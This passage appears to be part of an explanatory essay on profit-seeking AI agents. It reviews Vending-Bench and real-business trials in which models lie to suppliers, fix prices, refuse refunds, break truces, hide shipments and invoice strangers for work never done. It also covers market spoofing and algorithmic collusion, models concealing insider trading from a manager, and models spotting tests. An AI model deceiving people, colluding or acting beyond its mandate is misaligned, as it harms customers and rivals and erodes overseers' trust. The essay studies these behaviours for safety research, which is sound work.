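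Opus 4.6 also lied to a supplier. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' findings, it got a 40% discount by claiming to buy from nobody else, although it had ordered from the supplier's competitors. In the Arena, it persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, a form of price-fixing that is illegal in most countries. When one rival ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it supplies at markups of 22% to 75%, as many human traders would.

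Its successor, Opus 4.7, also invented price quotes from other suppliers. GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, cited only real prices. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid them all and Opus 4.7 paid none, yet GPT-5.5 made more money in the Arena. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May, showed none of the lying or power-seeking seen in earlier Claude models, although it still sometimes fixed prices. It also earned much less, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with honesty, so the result is weak evidence that good conduct lowers profits. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left the vending machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of a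 Coke well above its competitors' even after sales had stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Opus 4.8's greater honesty might explain some of that gap, because Opus 4.7 used invented quotes to bargain.

In June, Claude Fable 5 went back to lying to suppliers but earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to start any price-fixing in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it finished behind both. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many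 emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. But the share of its emails that tried to coordinate prices was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

Opus 5 followed in the summer and earned $11,182 on average when it ran alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in the Arena it broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, after breaking one truce it kept this from Kimi K3 for a week while the other two models undercut Kimi K3's prices. It also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

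By September, the models tested no longer colluded, but more of them lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three new models, each of which ran alone six times and competed against the others in four Arena games. None colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times, but all three deceived suppliers.

Opus 5.5 once lowered each price it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. It added that the distributor had just closed because the owner had retired. xAI's Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to match a price of $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45, when the real price was $2.55. It also wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments that suppliers had sent by mistake. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that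 Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also sold stock that it had promised to withdraw.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made the figure up on purpose. The count is therefore fairly trustworthy, but it probably misses some lies.

### Earnings and conduct compared

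The balances below are averages from solo runs, but some of the behavior comes from Arena games, because a model running alone has no rivals to collude with.

| Model | Solo balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for; no collusion |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, paid almost no refunds, joined or proposed cartels in all six Arena games |
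| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented supplier quotes, paid no refunds, fixed prices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds; no collusion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid refunds; broke two truces |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, promised refunds it didn't pay, organized a cartel |
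| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and refunded everyone; joined some cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten | No lies found; fixed prices sometimes |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten | Lied to a supplier; started every cartel in its Arena games |

Conduct and earnings are not clearly related. The model with the best score never lied, but the second-best did. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena but earned about a third less when each ran alone, so the two results could be used to support different conclusions. Balances also vary a lot between runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, far larger than that model's $245 lead over Opus 4.7.

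Comparing models can't establish whether dishonesty increases earnings, because the models differ in many other ways. Opus 4.8 might have earned more if it had lied, or even less. A better experiment would give the same model two sets of instructions, one of which forbids lying, and compare the balances.

### What the misconduct was worth

Refusing refunds, one kind of misconduct, seems to have earned Opus 5 very little. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover six runs and the two models faced similar complaints, Opus 5 saved about $108 a run, or 1% of what it made in an average solo year.

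Opus 4.6 gave a higher estimate in its end-of-year review, where it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. Even $400 would be only 5% of its balance. The model also saved time, since every email used up part of its simulated day.

In a real shop, customers who don't get a refund might shop elsewhere. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the factors that drive sales in the simulation, but doesn't list how customers have been treated. If complaints have no effect on later sales, the agent has lost the usual commercial reason to pay refunds. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails.

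Lying to suppliers looks more profitable. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which would save $1,050 on 3,000 sodas. But GPT-6 Astra reached the top of the table without lying, so a good negotiator doesn't seem to need to. The simulated suppliers believed what they heard, whereas a real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice or know what the competition charges.

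Price-fixing has a built-in weakness, which may explain why Opus 5 broke so many truces. Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option. Suppose three machines share 90 customers, each can costs $1.00 to buy, and all three agree to charge $2.50. Each sells 30 cans and makes $45. A machine that secretly drops its price to $2.40 takes all 90 customers and makes $126, until the others respond. If the price war then pushes everyone down to $1.10, each makes $3. So every member gains from the agreement, and every member is tempted to cheat on it. Opus 4.8 tried to hold its cartels together by threatening price wars against anyone who cut prices. (Trading and pricing programs can reach high prices without exchanging any messages, which is harder to detect.)

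A successful cartel leaves customers worse off. In one of its cartels, Opus 4.8 raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and the extra money counted towards its score in the same way as the rest.

### Same objective, different habits

All of these models had the same goal and much the same opportunities, but they behaved differently. The objective made certain kinds of misconduct profitable, but whether a model engages in them must depend largely on training. Even models from the same company differed, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol did.

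The models' stated reasons also vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 usually turned down unethical moves because of the possible consequences. It once rejected a cartel as risky and probably against the rules. In another run, it noticed that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that price coordination wasn't on the list of offences, and went ahead with it. A model that refuses for such reasons would presumably behave worse wherever it expected no punishment.

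Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run planned to present it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an offence rather than how much harm it does. Quiet price-fixing and small lies to suppliers are harder to detect than outright fraud.

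The same testers think models pick up bad behaviour when their training environments reward it. This fits what happened to the versions of o3 that learned to please their grader. But outsiders can't see most of what developers train models on, so they can't check whether Opus 5 learned to break truces in some other simulated market or worked it out during the test.

Other tests didn't predict this behaviour very well. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. Five days later, as TechFeed points out, Andon Labs published the results with the broken truces. Both findings can be true, because an audit may consist mostly of conversations in which the model gains nothing by lying, while during a year of haggling it has a reason to lie almost every day.

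### The permissive prompt

The instruction to do what it takes could explain some of the misconduct. A person whose boss said that only the bank balance mattered might reasonably conclude that the boss wanted hard bargaining. Anthropic says the wording was unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimization. Anthropic isn't certain how much the wording contributed, but it advises developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling the model to maximize a narrow measure of success.

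Some defenders of the models compare the test to Diplomacy, a board game in which good players lie to each other and remain friends, and which an honest person can play well. Critics reply that Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game of deception, while the vending prompt never mentions lying. On this view, a decent employee told to do "whatever it takes" would ask what that included, or would assume it meant within the law.

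I think the critics have the stronger argument, because GPT-6 Astra had the same job and never lied. The prompt might be necessary for the misconduct, but it clearly isn't sufficient. A real owner might also write such a prompt without much thought. A clearer instruction may help. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test in which AI systems manage other AI systems. In that test, an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

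Complaints to management didn't restrain the models either. In the Opus 5 tests, agents could report problems, but every report got the same automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened.

### Knowing that it is a simulation

The models often appear to detect that their customers are simulated. Opus 4.6 wrote about "in-game time", and Andon Labs' researchers thought it had probably detected that it was in a simulation, according to a Sky News report republished by Radio Royal. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Cheating an imaginary customer harms nobody, and a model that does it may not cheat real customers, just as most people who rob banks in video games don't plan to rob real ones.

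This excuse works only if the model can reliably tell a simulation from the real thing. In results reported by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, one from a test and one from real use, and the model picked out the test 80% of the time. When it saw a single test conversation, it recognized it as a test only 45.5% of the time. A model with that record will sometimes mistake a real customer for a simulated one. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has similarly objected that nobody has shown that models can separate benchmarks from real operations the way people separate video games from life.

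But a model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than it would in a real business. So even if we know that a model was aware of the simulation, we can't tell whether its real conduct would be better or worse than the table suggests, and the only way to find out is to look at real businesses.

### Shops with real customers

The first AI-run shops were too badly managed for their ethics to matter much. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and told it to make a profit. The model once told customers that it would visit them in a blazer and tie. A similar shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost hundreds of dollars. To Vima, which carried the newspaper's account, reports that the shop had no sensors or door locks, that a journalist stocked the shelves, and that customers were trusted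 to pay.

By August 2025, Andon Labs was operating seven machines, which had made more than $14,000 in sales and served over 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company monitors them for power-seeking, deception and reward hacking, and for more ordinary problems such as scamming customers. Andon Labs has since opened a shop and a café run by AI. Distill Intelligence reports that one of its agents, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (somewhat over $4,000) and lost money on an event it hosted for the exposure. A business that expects to last might accept such a loss to become better known, but it might also cite exposure afterwards to excuse the loss.

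Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave a model a goal closer to maximizing money by any means than any of these agents had. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model got a working iPhone app, a bank account, an unlocked computer and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible, right away. It made some useful changes to the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and it lied and sent spam. After 24 hours, the app had gone from 61 users to 66 and had no new revenue.

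The models behaved worse in the follow-up. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to "make as much money as possible". Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers on the website Hacker News and spammed them so aggressively that one user complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then used the payment company Stripe to invoice strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately.

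These strangers were real, so the misconduct in Vending-Bench can't all be explained by models playing along with a game. (The models might have thought this was a test too, but then their ability to tell tests from reality is even less reliable.) The seven models sent 2,797 spam emails and made no revenue. Together they lost nearly $3,200, of which about $2,800 was the cost of running them. Most of them chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

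The fraud failed partly because the model wasn't skilled enough. A more capable model could write a more convincing invoice, and because sending invoices costs almost nothing, a fraud that works on one person in a thousand can still be profitable. Real people and companies also resisted in ways the simulation's suppliers didn't. Email providers blocked the spam, a recipient complained publicly, and nobody paid for work they hadn't ordered.

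### Fifteen businesses, fifteen losses

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with stricter rules in which three of the newest models each invented and ran five real businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and no human help. The models couldn't contact people who hadn't asked to hear from them. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

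All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales in five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The rules blocked the spam and made it harder for the agents to keep an unhappy customer's money. They may have prevented a repeat of September's behaviour, but the comparison with September is weak because the models, the tools and the length of the test also differed. To measure the rules' effect, Andon Labs would have to run the same models without them, which would expose the public to some spam.

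GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, having spent only $65 per business on advertising. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. The conclusion was correct for these 77 hours, since all 15 businesses lost money and one that spent nothing would have beaten them.

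Claude Fable 5.2 found 11 paying customers. Its worst-performing business, which sold printed funeral programmes at a day's notice, made two sales and lost $503, the lowest score of the 15 businesses. Those two customers presumably still got something they needed in a bad week. Over three days, profit mostly measured how little each model had spent. The business might have scored better in a longer test, because advertising and a website cost money at the start and can bring in customers for months.

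## Money from markets: trading and pricing agents

A trading program doesn't have to find customers, because a stock exchange matches its orders with those of strangers. If it trades in small enough amounts, it may have no reason to influence anyone, even though its objective is money.

### A trader too small to move the price

Suppose a program buys 100 shares at $10 because it predicts that the price will be $11 tomorrow. If it is right, it makes $100. The company has millions of shares, so the price will reach $11 whether or not the program buys any. Economists call a trader whose trades don't affect the price a price taker.

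Tomorrow's price depends on other people's beliefs, but the program's order doesn't affect those beliefs. The program therefore has no control incentive on them, just as the coat seller had none on the weather, and it can earn more only by predicting better.

A trading program that can only place small orders still depends on people, because somebody has to buy its shares and a bank has to honour the proceeds, but its orders don't make them more or less likely to do so. If the program can also post on social media, it could affect the price by influencing what its readers believe.

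### When other people react

Large orders move prices. A big purchase uses up the cheapest shares on offer. It also partly reveals what the buyer knows, as Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) note in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. A trader with good information therefore has a reason to buy less than it otherwise would, to keep the price from rising too far before it finishes buying.

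A trader with no information can also profit from the way others read its orders. Suppose each share a program buys raises the price by one cent, and each share it sells lowers the price by one cent. It buys 100 shares, which pushes the price from $10 to $11, and pays $10.50 on average. If nobody else reacts, selling the shares pushes the price back to $10, and the program receives $10.50 on average, so it makes no profit.

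Now suppose other traders notice the rise, conclude that somebody has good news about the company, and buy enough shares to push the price to $12. The program sells its shares as the price falls from $12 to $11, receives $11.50 on average, and makes $100.

If the program trades n shares and the other traders' reaction raises the price by r, its profit before fees is nr. The program's own effect on the price cancels out, so all of the profit comes from changing what other people believe. The program loses money if they decide the shares are now too expensive and sell, because r is then negative.

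Messages can raise r, just as orders can, and those messages may be true. For example, an investor who buys shares and then publishes real evidence that the company is undervalued profits by influencing people, but also leaves them better informed.

### Spoofing

Traders on an exchange can post offers that wait for someone to accept them. The order book lists these offers, and many traders read it for clues about where the price is going. Spoofing means posting an offer to mislead those traders, without intending to trade.

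*On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) describes a buyer who first posts an offer to sell, to signal a surge in supply. Suppose she wants 1,000 shares and the lowest offer is $10.00. She offers to sell 20,000 shares at $10.05. Other sellers expect the price to fall and lower their offers to $9.97. She buys her 1,000 shares, saves $30 and cancels the big order. She risks having to sell shares she wanted to keep if somebody places a large enough buy order before she cancels.

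Her offer works only if other people think she wants to sell, so it fails Korsgaard's test of consent in the same way as a lie, even though she never states anything false and anyone could accept the offer while it lasts.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested a hand-written spoofing strategy in a simulated market. The market had 500 traders who bid more or less at random, 500 who compared the price with their own estimate of the share's value, and 10 fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. Spoofing was profitable at nearly every setting, and it harmed the traders who read the order book. Smaller fake orders drew less of a reaction and earned less. Traders could protect themselves by ignoring the order book, but they would also lose the information from genuine orders.

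### Whether learning programs discover manipulation

A programmer wrote that spoofing strategy on purpose. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether a program would discover manipulation unprompted. Mizuta simulated a market with one stock and 900 ordinary traders, who each predicted the price from a combination of the stock's underlying value, the recent trend and random noise.

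The AI trader could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, and it made this choice 800 times. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It started with 10,000 random sequences of choices, kept the 400 that made the most money, and mostly replaced the rest with altered mixtures of those 400. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated markets.

The winning trader bought heavily early on, which raised the price. It then slowed its buying while the other, trend-following traders kept pushing the price up, and it sold to them at a profit. This is the same trick as in the example above, and the trader's design did not specify it.

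Mizuta then repeated the search with prices that the AI trader couldn't affect. Developers usually test trading programs this way, through backtesting, which calculates what a program would have earned at historical prices. The trader now mostly bought when the stock was cheap compared with its underlying value, and it didn't manipulate anyone. The objective was profit in both searches, so the difference came from whether the trader's choices could affect the price.

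Mizuta's result is good evidence that a learner can discover manipulation as a strategy, but weak evidence about how easily it would do so in a real market. Mizuta ran the full search only once. The ordinary traders made the same random choices in every simulation, so the winning strategy may be fitted to the quirks of one market. These traders were also easy to influence, since the maximum weight they could give to past price movements was 100 times the maximum for underlying value.

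Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report in *TradeGauntlet* that Byrd trained a reinforcement-learning trader that discovered how to spoof, and that Wang and Wellman modelled how manipulators and detectors adapt to each other.

If a trading program manipulates a real market, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. Mizuta cites a legal analysis by Scopino, who argued that under US rules a person who builds such a program may not be liable if they didn't intend the manipulation. Mizuta concludes that regulators may need to make builders responsible for preventing it.

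### High profits without an agreement

Traders can also gain at other people's expense by jointly limiting how much they trade. In a simplified version of Dou and colleagues' model, two traders know that a share is worth $110, while everyone else expects it to be worth $100. Each share either of them buys raises the price they both pay by 10 cents.

| What they do | Shares each buys | Price | Profit for each |
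|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33.3 | $106.67 | $111 |
| Both hold back | 25 | $105.00 | $125 |
| One holds back and the other cheats | 25 and 37.5 | $106.25 | $94 and $141 |

If both traders hold back, each makes 12.5% more than by competing. The price also ends up further from the true value, so other investors learn less from it.

Each trader could gain about $16 by cheating for one round. But if the other trader responds by competing, both lose about $14 in every round until they hold back again. With a discount factor of 0.95, two rounds of punishment cost the cheat about $26, more than it gained. The traders don't need to communicate for this to work, as long as each can tell from the price when the other has cheated.

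Simple learning programs can learn to collude on prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. They still did this when the researchers changed the number of sellers or made their costs or demand unequal.

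Dou and colleagues found the same pattern in trading. In their main experiments, two Q-learning traders knew the true value of an asset and traded it repeatedly alongside people trading at random. In calm markets, the traders learned to hold back, and to compete hard for about two rounds after a suspicious price movement. They earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, which was roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. The extra profit disappeared when the traders could not see the previous price, which had served as a signal between them.

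In noisy markets, the traders made extra profits for a different reason. A trader that buys aggressively sometimes loses a lot through bad luck. It then gives that action a low rating and avoids it, so it never corrects the rating. After a lucky gain, it repeats the action and eventually corrects the inflated rating. Both traders therefore end up trading too cautiously, which is profitable when both do it.

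Dou and colleagues call the AI traders' caution "artificial stupidity". When the researchers forced one trader to trade aggressively for a round, it made more money and the other didn't retaliate. Each trader was therefore passing up profit, so we can't explain its caution by what would have raised its score. The traders weren't signalling to each other, but other investors still faced less accurate prices.

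### Objections about words, time and realism

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a reasonable complaint about the word, especially for traders that are merely cautious, but investors still trade at worse prices. The lack of an agreement may even make the problem harder to deal with, because antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent.

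A more serious objection is that these programs take a long time to learn. Dou and colleagues' traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior stabilized. That would take between about eight months and 1,600 years at one round per second, or between about six hours and 19 months at a thousand rounds per second. Firms can speed this up by training in a simulation, as hedge funds often do, but a program that learned to cooperate with simulated rivals might not cooperate with real ones.

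The markets in these experiments are also much simpler than real ones. Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakened as the number of informed traders grew, and their main results come from markets with only two such traders. According to Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), competitors could easily exploit older kinds of learning program, which gives firms a reason not to use them.

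### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need millions of rounds of practice. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor also being an AI. Unlike the vending agents that formed cartels by email, the two copies couldn't message each other.

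The pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, which charged $1.79 on average in the last 50 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged $1.92. Each firm made about 22% more profit than it would have at the competitive price.

Small changes in wording had large effects. One version of the instructions to GPT-4 repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and another noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to high prices, but the first led to much higher ones, even though models given either version already knew that lower prices sell more. A similar effect appeared in auctions, where bidders made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when reminded that low bids are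 cheaper, and 0.6% when reminded that high bids win.

Reasoning about avoiding a price war contributed to the high prices. Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the GPT-4 runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the runs continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the model's own explanations would be, because the researchers changed the reasoning and observed the effect.

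But the models weren't simply calculating what would earn the most. A threat of future punishment should matter less to a firm that cares less about the future. Yet when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profits were always preferable to later ones, the average price only fell from $1.689 to $1.685, and the notes mentioned price wars more often. When a model with the first version of the instructions competed against one with the second, the second charged less and made more money. A firm that noticed this might switch to the second version, which could bring prices down somewhat.

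This experiment was also simple, with only two firms in most runs and a fixed number of rounds. However, Fish and colleagues report that firms including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. Asking a model whether it would collude may not tell its owner much, since GPT-4 answered that it wouldn't but did so in the experiment.

Competition between AI sellers can fail in other ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up markets without communicating, each specializing in different goods. It also describes work from 2026 in which a shopping platform and its sellers independently learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants.

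In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies not to blame their software: "'The model did it' is not compliance." This puts pressure on companies to understand their pricing tools, but prosecutors may still struggle to prove an agreement if two models reached high prices separately.

### Insider trading and the profit-seeking persona

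In 2023, the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested whether a language model would break the rules under pressure to make money. GPT-4 played a trading agent at a fictional firm that had had a bad quarter. A colleague told it confidentially about a merger that would soon be announced. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. The instructions strongly affected how often it made the trade.

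The model in the test may have lied because it worked out that lying would protect the profit, or because it was continuing a familiar story about a crooked trader. To separate these explanations, Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, rebuilt the scenario with two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. After the trade, the manager asks whether the agent had inside information. Shkolnikov measured how much probability each model gave to the concealing answer compared with the truthful one.

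The models were more inclined to conceal the tip when the manager didn't know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This suggests concealment depended partly on whether it could mislead anyone. But the effect was much smaller for negatively worded questions, at 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

Shkolnikov also told some copies that their objective was to maximize quarterly returns, and varied whether hiding the inside information would keep or lose the gains from the trade. In one version, the firm would reverse the trade if the agent admitted using the information. In the other, it would reverse the trade if the agent *didn't* admit it. The table shows how much the profit objective increased concealment for positively worded questions.

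| Model | Concealment keeps the gains | Concealment loses the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | +12 points | +3 points |
| Qwen 3.6 | +9 points | +4 points |

The objective made the models somewhat more secretive whether or not honesty paid. If they had been following it, they should have become more honest when honesty paid. Each effect can be split into a constant part and a part that changes sign with the payoff. The constant part would be 7.5 points for Gemma and 6.5 for Qwen, and the payoff part would be 4.5 for Gemma and 2.5 for Qwen. On this reading, most of the effect came from something other than the money. Perhaps being told to maximize returns makes a model act like the kind of trader who hides things.

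Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did poorly on questions testing whether they understood which answer would lose them the gains. A model that misread the rule might have hidden the tip in a mistaken attempt to make money. However, the profit objective increased concealment in all eight combinations of model, wording and payoff, which makes it harder to explain the result by incentives alone.

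So far, language models with ordinary trading jobs have behaved better than these scenarios might suggest. Nandi and colleagues found no sign of spoofing in 1,680 simulated sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The only alerts came from models accidentally trading with themselves.

If Shkolnikov's result holds up, removing the financial reward for concealment might not stop it in a model told to make money. A model *trained* on trading profits could behave differently, because training would reinforce concealment that made money and penalize concealment that lost it.

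## Objectives that remove the reward for influencing people

Mizuta's trading program, whose objective was profit throughout, learned to manipulate a simulated market when its orders could move prices and to buy cheap shares when they couldn't. Designers may therefore be able to remove the reward for influencing people while keeping a score that depends on them, by changing which of the system's effects count. They can also give the system a goal that has nothing to do with people, or one that includes people's own views about how they want to change.

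### Goals with no people in them

If a system's score is the number of formal proofs that a checking program accepts, flattering a mathematician won't raise it. Some physical targets work the same way. For example, a test rig can score a program's designs for a lighter bridge by measuring how much weight each one holds. The system might exploit a fault in the checker or the rig, but it wouldn't need to deceive a person to do so.

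If the proof program runs for long enough, its results depend on people, because engineers can switch it off and somebody pays for its electricity. If its score adds up proofs over ten years, a funder who finds the work exciting could make thousands of extra proofs possible, so the program can have a control incentive on the funder's opinion. Designers can remove most of this incentive by scoring each proof separately, because pleasing the funder next year doesn't help with today's proof.

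People also become involved again when they grade an AI system's work. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant consider a city that asks an AGI to design its transit system. The planners first test the AGI on invented data and like the result. How much the test should reassure them depends on what the AGI knows about planners.

Suppose one in ten of the AGI's designs is good, and the planners approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve nine good ones and nine bad ones, so an approved design has a 50% chance of being good. Now suppose the AGI understands the planners well enough to make the bad designs as convincing as the good ones. The planners then approve nine good designs and 81 bad ones, and the chance falls to 10%, the same as for a design picked at random.

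Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want more research on systems that don't model people at all, so that human judgement can serve as an independent audit. They also worry about bugs. A programming error that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving system leaves some puzzles unsolved, but the same error could be far worse in a system with a detailed model of what people want.

An audit can still select for deception. If the planners reject every design whose flaws they notice, and the engineers adjust the AGI after each rejection, the planners may end up accepting a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure from training directly on approval, since it applies much less often.

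Leaving people out has major drawbacks. It is hard to say what makes a transit system good without mentioning passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers. A system trained in a computer-generated world would probably know less about people than one trained on human writing, but language models get most of their abilities from human writing. People who check how a system reasons also teach it about themselves, so avoiding models of people could require giving up a useful form of oversight. The approach suits physics and engineering much better than sales, nursing or teaching.

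### A predictor with no goals

A system could also know a lot about people without having goals that involve them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but not act to change it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads this work at LawZero, a nonprofit. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to affect the world. They want to increase only intelligence and limit the other two.

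An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including text by people with a reason to lie. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes training data that marks verified facts differently from people's claims. For example, the data might record a coat's weight as a fact, but record "this is the warmest coat in the world" only as something a seller wrote. Someone could then ask the system how likely the coat is to be the warmest, instead of getting what a seller would say. Bengio argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, so people could trust it when it expressed high confidence.

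The predictor could be used as a guardrail. Before a sales agent sends an email, the predictor could estimate the chance that it will mislead the customer, and other software could block the email if that chance is too high. The predictor gains nothing from the sale, but the sales agent still does. If the agent learns from which emails get through, it has a reason to find ones whose risk the predictor underestimates.

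Predictions can influence people too. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If developers scored the system on the accuracy of its published forecasts, it would be rewarded for forecasts that make themselves true. To avoid this, developers have to train it on outcomes that its forecasts couldn't have affected.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for a predictor of this kind. Bengio argues, in part, that predictors with their own goals make up an extremely small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. Thorstad's Dreamland example showed that counting possibilities proves little by itself, so the argument also depends on training not favoring the dangerous predictors.

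A predictor may also not be useful enough to compete with agents. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system that can't act will have trouble learning what causes what. For example, people who get more emails from a shop may buy more coats, but perhaps only because the shop writes most often to its keenest customers. The shop could find out whether the emails matter by choosing at random who gets more of them. A predictor could learn from experiments that people run, but it would depend on them to run the right ones.

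Wiblin (2026) interviewed Bengio and reports that he now believes developers could turn the honest predictor into a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as reliable in practice and worry it will arrive too late to matter. Even if they are wrong, the agent would still need a goal, and if that goal were profit, its score would depend on people again.

### Ignoring the system's own effect

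A recommender's score has to depend on how users respond, because its job is to find things they like. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes keeping the user's response in the score but calculating it as though the system hadn't changed the user.

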